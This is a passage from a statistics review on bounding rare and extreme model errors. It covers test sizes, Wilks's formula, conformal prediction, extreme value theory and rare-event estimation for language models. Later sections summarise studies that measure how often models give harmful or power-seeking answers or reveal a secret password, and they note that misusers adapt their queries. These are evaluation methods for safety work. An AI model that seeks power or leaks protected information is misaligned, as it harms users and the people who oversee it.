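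Raising confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of test cases needed by about half, from 3/p to 4.6/p, whereas cutting p to a tenth requires ten times as many cases.

A larger test can support the same claim despite a few exceedances. The condition is that k or fewer exceedances would have a probability of at most 5% if the true share were p:

Σ (N choose j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j) ≤ 0.05, summing from j = 0 to k.

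The table gives the smallest test that supports each claim with 95% confidence.

| Exceedances seen | At most 5% | At most 1% | At most 0.1% | At most one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 7,752 | 7.8 million |

The larger tests are more likely to pass a good model. If 0.5% of a model's errors exceed the tolerance, the claim of "at most 1%" is true, but the model has only a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no exceedances in 299 cases. It has about a 46% chance of passing one that allows up to three in 773 cases.

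The developer has to choose the row before the test. Someone who plans for 59 cases, sees one exceedance and then extends the test to 93 has given the model two chances to pass. A model that exceeds the tolerance in exactly 5% of cases would pass this two-stage test 7.5% of the time.

### Wilks's formula and reactor safety

Instead of checking a tolerance, a user may want to read a limit from the data. The largest of N values falls below the true Q95 only if all N do, which has probability 0.95^N. More generally, the largest value exceeds the level that a share γ of outcomes stay below with probability

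β = 1 − γ^N.

Engineers call this Wilks's formula, after the statistician Samuel Wilks. With γ = 0.95 and N = 59, β is just over 95%. This gives a "95/95" statement, meaning that with 95% confidence, at least 95% of outcomes are below the largest value in the sample. The zero-failure rule also gives 59 because both calculations use the probability that N cases all miss the top 5%.

Nuclear engineers apply the formula to simulated accidents. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to their field in the early 1990s. An older approach was to simulate unrealistically unfavourable conditions and show that even those were safe. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* contrasts this with the "best estimate" approach, which simulates realistic conditions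 and then allows for uncertainty. Engineers draw the uncertain inputs at random, run the simulation, and repeat this 59 times. If the highest fuel temperature in the 59 runs is below the safety limit, they can make a 95/95 statement that the fuel temperature stays below that limit.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a "high level of probability" that a reactor's emergency cooling will meet its safety criteria. In the *Final Safety Evaluation for WCAP-16009-P, Revision 0* (2004), NRC staff accepted a 95/95 method from the reactor company Westinghouse for accidents in which a large cooling pipe breaks. The method uses 124 runs because it covers three outputs at once: the peak temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel and two measures of how much they oxidise. Each output has its own limit, which leaves out some share of possible runs. Together, the three limits leave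 out as much as the third-largest value of a single output would, so the method needs as many runs as the table above gives for two exceedances.

The staff considered 95% high enough because the analysis already assumes a large pipe break and an equipment failure. The remaining 5% is therefore a share of very rare events. For a model that makes a million routine predictions, the same 95/95 statement would allow 50,000 errors above the limit.

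The 59 values are also outputs of a simulation, not its errors. They reflect only the uncertainty in the inputs that the engineers chose to vary, and the ranges of those inputs depend partly on engineering judgement.

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, criticise the method because its result is hard to repeat. By the M/(N + M) rule, a second set of 59 runs has a 50% chance of producing a higher maximum than the first. Pál and Makai drew 1,000 samples of 59 values from a skewed distribution whose true 95th percentile was 27.7, and the sample maxima ranged from 22 to 132. They also point out that the same 59 runs support a claim about 98% of outcomes, but with only 70% confidence.

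The guarantee still holds despite this variation. In the simulation, about 940 of the 1,000 maxima were above the true Q95, close to the expected 95%. But the variation makes a single maximum a poor estimate of Q95, and a 95/95 statement can be true even when some conditions cause failures. If 1% of possible conditions violate a safety limit, 59 runs will miss all of them 55% of the time.

Pál and Makai recommend fixing the limit in advance and counting the runs that stay below it, which extends the zero-failure rule to allow a few runs above the limit. Their table of acceptable counts is slightly too lenient because it uses a normal approximation. It allows two runs above the limit in 120, but the exact calculation requires at least 124 runs. Another remedy is to use a larger sample and take the second- or third-largest value as the limit, because these vary less than the maximum.

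### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction applies the same argument to prediction intervals. In its simplest form, the developer sets aside n calibration cases that played no part in training, and then:

1. calculates the absolute error of each calibration case;
2. sorts the errors and takes the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α) rounded up and α is the share of misses the user will accept;
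3. adds and subtracts that error around every new prediction.

A new error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions among the calibration errors, so it falls within the interval with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration cases and an α of 5%, k is 95 and the coverage is exactly 95%. The guarantee holds for any model, but a poor model produces wide intervals.

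If α is below 1/(n + 1), k would have to be n + 1, but there are only n calibration errors. The method then returns an infinitely wide interval, which always contains the true value but is useless. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, describe this as a serious limitation for flood protection and financial reserves, where regulators may demand very high confidence. A finite interval requires at least 19 calibration cases for 95% coverage, 999 for 99.9%, and 999,999 for a miss rate of one in a million. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) also concludes that stricter coverage requires extrapolating beyond the data. Pasche and colleagues extrapolate by fitting a curve to the largest calibration errors, which requires assumptions about the tail.

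Conformal prediction needs only 19 cases for 95% coverage, while Wilks's formula needs 59, because conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. A developer has only one such set, and its coverage may be lower. With 19 cases, 38% of calibration sets produce intervals that cover less than 95% of future cases, and 14% produce intervals that cover less than 90%.

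*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) finds the same problem with larger sets. With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, about 46% of conformal predictors cover less than 90% of cases, and about 10% cover less than 86%. The paper proposes guaranteeing a minimum coverage with a stated confidence instead, as Wilks's formula does. With 100 cases, a developer who wants 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage would use the 96th-smallest error instead of the 91st. This makes the intervals wider, but the guarantee applies to the developer's own predictor.

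### Bounds on the rest of the distribution

A conformal interval limits one percentile of the errors. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounds the whole cumulative error curve. The method sorts the test losses (a loss is any score for how bad a prediction was, such as its absolute error) and calculates a lower bound on the height of the true curve at each one. These bounds depend only on the loss's rank and the number of test cases, and with 95% confidence they all hold at once.

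A curve that is too low makes large losses look more common than they are, so every percentile and average calculated from it is an upper bound on the true one. These bounds all hold at the same time, so a user or an auditor can choose the measure after the test. Someone who cares only about large losses can drop the lower part of the curve, which tightens the bound on the rest.

Test results can bound a percentile of the errors without further information, but they can guarantee an upper limit on the MAE only with a known maximum error or assumptions about the error distribution. For example, a test of 1,000 cases with no large error cannot rule out that 0.3% of cases have errors of a million, which would add about 3,000 to the MAE.

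In one experiment, Snell and colleagues set the threshold at which an image-recognition model reports that an object is present. For each measure, they chose the threshold with the lowest guaranteed loss. Losses ran from 0 to 1. The table shows the tightest guarantee for each measure.

| Measure | Guaranteed loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| High percentile | 0.166 | 0.132 |
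| Average of the worst cases | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The guaranteed average loss is about 15% above the actual average, but the guaranteed loss for the worst cases is twice the actual figure, because few test cases lie in the tail. When the researchers used one type of bound throughout and chose the threshold based on the guaranteed average, the guaranteed percentile loss was 0.203. Choosing the threshold based on the guaranteed percentile loss lowered that loss to 0.179 but raised the guaranteed average from 0.088 to 0.101.

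*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tightens these bounds by making a guarantee about a fixed number of future cases instead of the underlying distribution. The N sorted calibration losses divide the scale into N + 1 gaps, and every way of distributing M future losses among the gaps is equally likely. Counting the arrangements with at least one loss in the top gap gives the M/(N + M) rule. The method draws many random arrangements, moves each future loss up to the top of its gap, calculates the chosen measure for each arrangement, and takes as its bound a value that few of the results exceed.

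Each experiment used 200 calibration cases and 500 future cases and was repeated 1,000 times. The older bounds kept the loss within the permitted limit in every run, so they were stricter than necessary. The new bound did so in 90% to 96% of runs, depending on the task and measure. When labelling objects in images, controlling the average of the worst cases took 3.3 labels per image instead of 6.8. A competing method that relies on a large-sample approximation stayed within the limit in only 84% of runs, too few to count as valid.

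### When future cases differ from the test cases

All these guarantees treat the test cases and the future cases as interchangeable. They can fail without any sign in the test results.

**Dependent cases** provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a developer tests a forecast on 3,000 consecutive hours and finds no error above the tolerance. If the errors were independent from hour to hour, this would support a claim that at most 0.1% of hours have an error above the tolerance. But if large errors last a whole day, the test contains only 125 separate days and supports a claim of at most 2.4% of days. The simplest solution is to count days, storms or hospitals instead of individual predictions, and to record the worst error in each.

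Using the same test to choose a model also makes the result a less reliable guide to future cases, because the chosen model may have passed by luck. Suppose 20 models each exceed the tolerance in slightly more than 1% of cases. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing a 299-case test, so if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Snell and colleagues correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false pass by the number of models. For 20 models, this raises the required number of cases from 299 to 597. Testing the chosen model on new cases avoids the need for this correction.

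A model can perform much worse on a subgroup than it does on average. Prediction intervals that cover 95% of all cases may cover 99% of a group that makes up nine-tenths of the population and only 59% of the remaining tenth. Pasche and colleagues note that coverage generally cannot be guaranteed for every possible input without further assumptions. A developer can calibrate separately for groups chosen in advance, but each group then needs enough cases of its own. Claiming with 95% confidence that at most 1% of errors exceed the tolerance in every one of ten groups requires 5,280 test cases, 528 per group, with no error above the tolerance.

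Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues designed their guarantee partly for this situation. In aircraft design, for example, engineers may want to know the error for each region of the structure, even though data are expensive and they have little of it for some regions.

Changed conditions are the hardest problem to fix. Suppose a model exceeds the tolerance in 10% of cases of one unusual kind and in no others. If that kind makes up 0.1% of the test source, a test of 2,995 cases has a 74% chance of showing no exceedance, in which case the developer will claim a rate of at most 0.1%. If the unusual kind later becomes 5% of all cases, the true rate will be 0.5%. A larger test from the old source would not reveal this, because the claim was correct for the old conditions.

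If the developer knows how the mix of cases has changed, it can help to weight each calibration case in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. Pasche and colleagues offer a weighted version of their method for data that change over time. In this example, each unusual case would count 50 times as much as before, but a test of 2,995 cases contains only about three of them, so the estimate for a twentieth of all future cases would depend on those three.

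A developer who doesn't know the new mix of cases may still be able to bound the rate of large errors. If no kind of case becomes more than r times as common, that rate cannot grow by more than a factor of r. With r = 50, to claim a rate of at most 0.1% in the new conditions, the developer must show a rate of at most 0.002% in the old ones, which takes about 150,000 test cases with no large errors. If a kind of case was missing from the test altogether, r is infinite and neither method works, so the developer has to collect cases of that kind.

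## Estimating errors larger than any yet seen

If only one case in a million has an error above a certain size, a test of 1,000 cases will probably contain no error that large. Counting test errors therefore cannot establish that size, and estimating it requires an assumption about how quickly errors become rarer as they grow. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest values in a sample, provides an assumption that is approximately true for most distributions when applied only to errors above a high enough threshold.

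### The generalised Pareto model

Choose a high threshold u, discard every absolute error below it, and subtract u from the rest. Statisticians call the results excesses. In the 1970s, Balkema, de Haan and Pickands proved that for a very wide range of distributions, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution once u is high enough:

P(|e| − u > x, given that |e| > u) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ).

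*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* compares this result to the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent values become approximately normal even if the values themselves are not.

The scale σ has the same units as the error and determines how quickly errors become rarer just above the threshold. The shape γ has no units and determines what happens further out:

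- If γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−x/σ), and the share of errors falls tenfold with every further 2.3σ. Normal and Laplace errors both have a shape of zero.
- If γ is positive, the tail is heavy. The share of errors above t eventually falls in proportion to 1/t^α, where α = 1/γ, so Student t errors with 3 degrees of freedom have a shape of 1/3.
- If γ is negative, no error can be larger than u + σ/|γ|.

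The mean excess is σ/(1 − γ), which is finite only if γ is below 1.

If k of the N test errors are above u, the estimated share of all errors above some larger value t is

P(|e| > t) ≈ (k/N) × (1 + γ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/γ).

Solving this for t gives the error that a chosen share p of cases exceeds:

t ≈ u + (σ/γ) × [((k/N)/p)^γ − 1].

Suppose 1% of a model's errors are above 10 and the scale is 2. The table shows how the estimates depend on the shape.

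| Shape | Error exceeded by 1 case in 1,000 | By 1 in 10,000 | By 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| 0 | 14.6 | 19.2 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 | 15.8 | 25.1 | 63.1 |
| 0.5 | 18.6 | 46.0 | 406 |

The shape makes little difference at one case in 1,000, but at one in a million the highest estimate is 22 times the lowest. The shape is also hard to estimate. With maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, its standard error is about (1 + γ)/√k. A test of 10,000 cases would have about 100 errors above 10, so if the fitted shape were 0.2, its 95% confidence interval would run from −0.04 to 0.44. Even with the scale held at 2, the estimated one-in-a-million error ranges from about 26 to 260 across that interval.

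### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold leaves more excesses to fit, but the generalised Pareto curve may not yet match them well. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which models the worst losses of a learning agent, describes the same trade-off. Junike and Oesting consider it reasonable in many applications to fit the curve to the largest 1% of errors.

Setting the threshold too low can give the wrong tail shape. Student t errors with 3 degrees of freedom have a true shape of 0.33, but a generalised Pareto curve that matches the slope and curvature of their tail at a threshold equal to the median absolute error has a shape of −0.17. That curve implies that no error can be larger than about six times the MAE, when almost 0.8% are. The matching shape is 0.21 at a threshold that 10% of errors exceed, and 0.31 at one that 1% exceed. Fitting the curve to all the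 excesses would be less wrong than matching it at one point, but would still mix the middle of the distribution with the tail.

If the generalised Pareto distribution is correct above u, it is also correct above any higher threshold v, with the same shape and a scale of σ + γ(v − u). A developer can therefore check the model by refitting it at several thresholds and looking for a range in which the estimated shape stays about the same. The mean excess should also change linearly as the threshold rises. Both checks become noisy at high thresholds, where few errors remain.

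### A neural network that prices options

Junike and Oesting tried the method on their own network, which estimates the price of American put options. These options give the holder the right to sell a stock at a fixed price at any time before a set date. The researchers could measure the network's errors exactly because a slower standard calculation gives the reference price from five inputs, including the fixed price, the time remaining and the volatility of the stock.

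The network was trained on 100,000 randomly generated contracts. Fitting the generalised Pareto model separately to the errors from each of the 100 test sets of 100,000 contracts showed how much the estimates vary between sets. All ten million errors together closely approximated the true error distribution.

The error of such a network has a finite maximum, so the shape cannot be positive. Standard fitting methods often do not account for this limit, so Junike and Oesting devised a method that always gives a negative shape. It first estimates the largest possible error from the largest observed errors, then finds the shape that best fits the excesses given that maximum.

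Using the 270 largest errors in each test put the threshold at about a third of a cent. The estimated probability of a larger error was 0.26%, give or take 0.03 percentage points, and the true figure was 0.25%. The estimated mean excess was 0.03 cents, almost the same as in the combined data, so when the network misprices a contract by more than a third of a cent, it is wrong by about 0.36 cents on average.

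The match between 0.26% and 0.25% is only weak evidence that the fitted curve is accurate, because the estimate at the threshold is practically a count (270 errors out of 100,000, or 0.27%). The estimates further into the tail are a better test. They agreed closely with the true shares for errors up to the size that one contract in 10,000 exceeds, whereas the limits from Markov's inequality were far too high. For rarer errors, the estimates became unreliable because they depended heavily on the estimated maximum.

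A test of 100,000 contracts contains about ten errors above the one-in-10,000 level. The method was therefore accurate where each test had some data, but it became unreliable before it reached errors larger than any in the test. The experiment supports using the model to describe large errors that are rare in a sample, but not to predict errors far larger than any the sample contains.

Junike and Oesting also drew the contracts evenly from a slightly narrower range than the training data, because many machine-learning methods do badly near the edge of the range they were trained on. A trader with contracts concentrated near that edge could see more large errors than these estimates suggest.

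### Forecasting the worst query

An average failure rate for a language model has the same weakness as an average error. Suppose one response in a million is harmful. Every query might carry the same risk, or one query in a million might produce a harmful response every time. In the second case, anyone who finds such a query can repeat the failure. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would probably show no failures in either case.

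Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to forecast how risky the worst of many thousands of queries will be. Instead of recording whether one response is harmful, they measure the probability p that a response to the query is harmful, which they call its elicitation probability. This gives a useful number even for queries that never produce a harmful response in the test. The forecast then takes four steps:

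1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises without limit as p approaches 1.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores.
3. Plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high against the score, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, and convert that score back to a probability.

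A straight line on this plot corresponds to a generalised Pareto distribution with a shape of zero. The method therefore avoids the difficulty of estimating the shape, but the accuracy of its forecasts depends on the shape being zero on this scale.

If the assumption holds, −ln p falls by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 6.1 and then 4.1, so the forecast probability for the worst query is 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000.

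Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of a specific harmful answer to any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models, and compared the results with those of a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. They also forecast the share of queries above a set probability and the chance of at least one harmful output in a whole deployment. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

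| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution. When the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the normal distribution's average error for the share of risky queries rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude, while the line's error fell slightly. Most of the additional queries are ordinary, and they affect the fitted normal distribution but provide little information about its tail.

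The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, but about 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This share rose to 86% for forecasts of 90,000 misuse queries from 900. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least three orders of magnitude on average.

The method also gave useful forecasts for other behaviour. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of instructions for acting as an assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as seeking power. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer had an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for forecasts based on a normal distribution. The method's error rose to 0.14 when no probability in the test had exceeded 0.5, which is when a developer most needs the forecast.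 Answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what a model does in open-ended work.

These forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover a million times as many, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### Measuring small probabilities

The forecast requires a probability for every test query, and estimating a small probability by direct sampling takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much testing only one response per request can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models. The table compares the share of requests that received a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next word with the share that received at least one harmful answer among 10,000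 random responses.

| Model | Single response | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To avoid drawing 10,000 responses for every request, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered distribution in which harmful responses are more common, then weighted each response by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses, whereas 500 direct samples would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

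Rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. Angell and colleagues therefore also predicted the worst case among unseen requests. They used 30% of a collection of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the chance that at least one of n others would have a probability above τ:

1 − C(τ)^n,

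where C(τ) is the share of evaluated requests with a probability of τ or less. The predictions were close to the results for the remaining 70%. However, this method uses the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so it gives no chance at all of a request riskier than the riskiest one evaluated. The random split also put rewordings of the same original requests in both groups, which made the unseen requests easier to predict.

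Rarer outputs are harder to estimate, and averages can make the estimates look more accurate than they are. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimated how often a small story-writing model continues a harmless opening with toxic text. Their method takes more of its samples from partial stories that seem likely to become toxic. Over 40 runs, one version's estimates averaged 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, within 1% of a reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. But the standard deviation between runs was 2.07 × 10⁻⁵, so a single run could easily be wrong by more than the probability itself. The reference value is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 28%, because it comes from about a million direct samples, which at that rate contained only 13 toxic stories.

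Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, judge estimates by a percentile because a limited number of runs may miss the rare, large errors that dominate a mean squared error. They report the number of orders of magnitude within which the error falls in 95% of runs. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their importance-sampling method had a 95th percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude on average, using 128 samples per estimate from a small model. For one group of events this rare, it was over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the altered distribution it samples from.

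Another approach samples gradually more extreme values. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used it to estimate how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly rewrote parts of existing stories and favoured changes that made the stories less typical. Yang and colleagues found that this method produced no examples of the events they studied that were rarer than about one in 100,000, possibly because small changes to a text seldom lead to an isolated kind of failure.

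The best estimator can also depend on which mistakes matter more. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared ways of estimating how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular next word, for words with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Their method divides a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be divided into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. A competing method recombines parts of the model's internal activity, wrongly treating them as independent, and it overestimates the rarest events most. The step-by-step method did as well or better when over- and underestimates counted about equally, but the competing method did better when underestimates counted much more.

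### When extrapolation fails

All these estimates assume that the largest errors in the test were independent. A weather model might make 120 large errors during ten storms. Treating those errors as independent gives a standard error of about 0.09 for a shape parameter near zero, but if each storm provides only about as much information as one independent error, the standard error is closer to 0.32.

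Dependence between errors also changes the chance of going a year without a large one. If one hour in 1,000 has an error above the tolerance and the hours are independent, the probability of a year without such an error is about 0.02%. If these errors always come in blocks of 12 hours, the probability is about 48%, although the long-run share of hours is the same. As with counts of failures, a developer can keep only the worst error in each block. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) instead extends the generalised Pareto model to series in which each value depends on earlier ones, and uses it to predict the next large value in three decades of summer temperatures in Milan.

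Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse the errors in the straight-line forecast of Jones and colleagues. Some of the error is random, because the ten highest scores vary from one test to the next, even if the true tail is perfectly straight on the plot. With ten scores, this randomness tends to make the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time.

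A second source of error is curvature in the tail, which makes the forecast too low if the true tail is heavier than the straight line implies and too high if it is lighter. Setting the threshold too low makes this error worse. The ten highest scores are the top 10% of a test of 100 queries but the top 1% of a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues' average error for the worst query fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude from the smaller test to the larger, and they suggest that the larger test samples further into the part of the distribution where the line is a good approximation.

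Estimates fail most seriously when the largest errors in use have a different cause from the largest errors in the test. If a test of model B contains only its errors of 0.5, no curve fitted to them can predict an error of 25.5. The checks on the threshold would not help, because they use only the errors in the test.

A different source of cases can cause the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the worst cases of two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment, even when the distributions are very similar by standard measures. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the source of cases, and they note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it.

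These problems also arise outside constructed examples. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts labelled toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

### Training models to fail predictably

If common cases carry no information about rare ones, a better forecasting method cannot help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. Each time, they used the test set to forecast the worst deployment scores, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error.

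In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of prompts were of a kind much more likely to make the model reveal it, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk scores made the password about as hard to extract, but reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

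In the other experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new method reduced squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts using the training tasks, the factors rose to 52 and 26 respectively. The new method also improved the agent's worst result more than ordinary training did.

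A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. In an early version of the password experiment, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method prevents this by letting each score influence training only in the direction that lowers it. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the real toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new test sets.

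Training requires scores for a simulated deployment, so the method saves effort mainly when a developer needs many later forecasts from small tests. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested them only on new examples of the training task types. If a kind of failure is missing from both the training tasks and the test, the forecast can still be much too low.

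## Whether any averaged score can measure performance on extremes

Someone choosing between two forecasters usually wants one score for each that reflects the days that matter most, such as those with floods, heatwaves or market crashes. Extreme outcomes are not the same as extreme errors, but the two often coincide because forecasters tend to be most wrong when something unusual happens. Ordinary days make up most of an average over all days, but averaging the errors over the extreme days alone can make a bad forecaster look better than a perfect one.

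### Grading only the disasters

In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes. Each is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know in advance, with variance 1/3, and a part that nobody can, with variance 2/3. The outcomes therefore follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The perfect forecaster predicts the knowable part. An "extremist" with the same knowledge adds 2.5 to every forecast.

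| Forecaster | MAE, all cases | MAE, largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist scores by far the worst overall but the best on the extremes. The perfect forecaster does worse there because a very high outcome usually needs both parts to be high, and it can predict only one of them. When the outcome is 2, the knowable part averages 0.67, so the perfect forecast is 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist's is 1.17 too high.

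Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a good strategy. They mention the Italian scientists convicted in 2012 for not warning of the L'Aquila earthquake, whom Italy's supreme court acquitted three years later. The dilemma is worst where outcomes are hard to predict. When nearly all the variation is predictable, the perfect forecaster scores best on the extremes too.

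The same effect can make a good model seem unable to predict records. Zhang and colleagues found that AI weather models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the errors were larger when the record was broken by a wider margin. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that this does not prove the models cannot extrapolate. Each model gave a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes, and even an ideal forecast of that kind falls further short as the outcome becomes more extreme. In the simulation above, the perfect forecaster's average shortfall grows from 1.33 to 2 when the outcome rises from 2 to 3.

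### A contest that forecasters can game

Choosing the cases by the forecast instead of the outcome removes this bias. The outcomes average 1 across all the cases where the perfect forecaster predicts 1. But forecasters who know the selection rule can then influence which cases are scored.

In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines a weather agency with two systems that forecast mean hourly rainfall. System A is automatic and cheap. System B costs more, and its operators see A's forecast before issuing their own. The two have similar squared errors overall, but B's operators say it is better in heavy rain. The agency decides to compare squared errors in heavy rain for a year, and will close B unless it does significantly better. It considers four rules for choosing which hours to compare.

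| Hours that count | How a system can exploit the rule |
|---|---|
| At least 20 mm fell | B always forecasts the rainfall it would expect if it knew that at least 20 mm would fall |
| Either system forecast at least 20 mm | When both forecasts would be lower, B raises its own to 20 if it expects 20 to score better than A's forecast |
| Either of the above | B does the same, and otherwise forecasts 19.9 whenever both forecasts would be below 20 |
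| A forecast at least 20 mm | A never forecasts more than 19.9, so no hours count and B closes |

The second rule fails because it can reward exaggerated forecasts. Suppose A forecasts 2 mm and B expects 15 mm. The hour does not count if B forecasts 15 mm, but it does if B forecasts 20 mm, and B then expects to beat A. Leaving aside the variance of the rainfall, which adds the same amount to both errors, B's expected squared error is (20 − 15)² = 25 and A's is (2 − 15)² = 169.

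### Scores that keep every case

A valid score for extremes has to include the ordinary cases and still be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. If the true density is g(y) and the weight is w(y), the forecast with the best expected score becomes proportional to w(y) × g(y). With a weight of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, forecasters do best by treating the outcome as certain to exceed the threshold.

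The usual starting point for a repair is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades a whole forecast distribution F against the outcome y:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y is z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is z or less and 0 otherwise. The score is the squared difference between the two, added up over all values of z, so lower is better. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

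The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared difference by a weight that depends on the level z instead of the outcome y. For example, a weight of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it emphasizes high outcomes. Every case still counts, including those in which the forecaster gave a warning and nothing happened.

Suppose 30 mm of rain falls on 10% of days and none on the others, and the threshold is 20 mm. Every day, an honest forecaster gives a 10% chance of 30 mm, a complacent one gives 0% and an alarmist gives 100%. Between 20 and 30 mm, the honest forecaster's F(z) is 0.9, so the score is 10 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.1 on a dry day and 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 on a wet one.

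| Forecaster | Dry day | Wet day | Average over all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Complacent | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Alarmist | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |

The alarmist scores best when only wet days are counted, but the honest forecaster scores best over all days. The honest forecaster's lead over the complacent one is small enough for a short test to reverse. A 20-day test has a 12% chance of including no wet days, in which case the complacent forecaster gets a perfect score.

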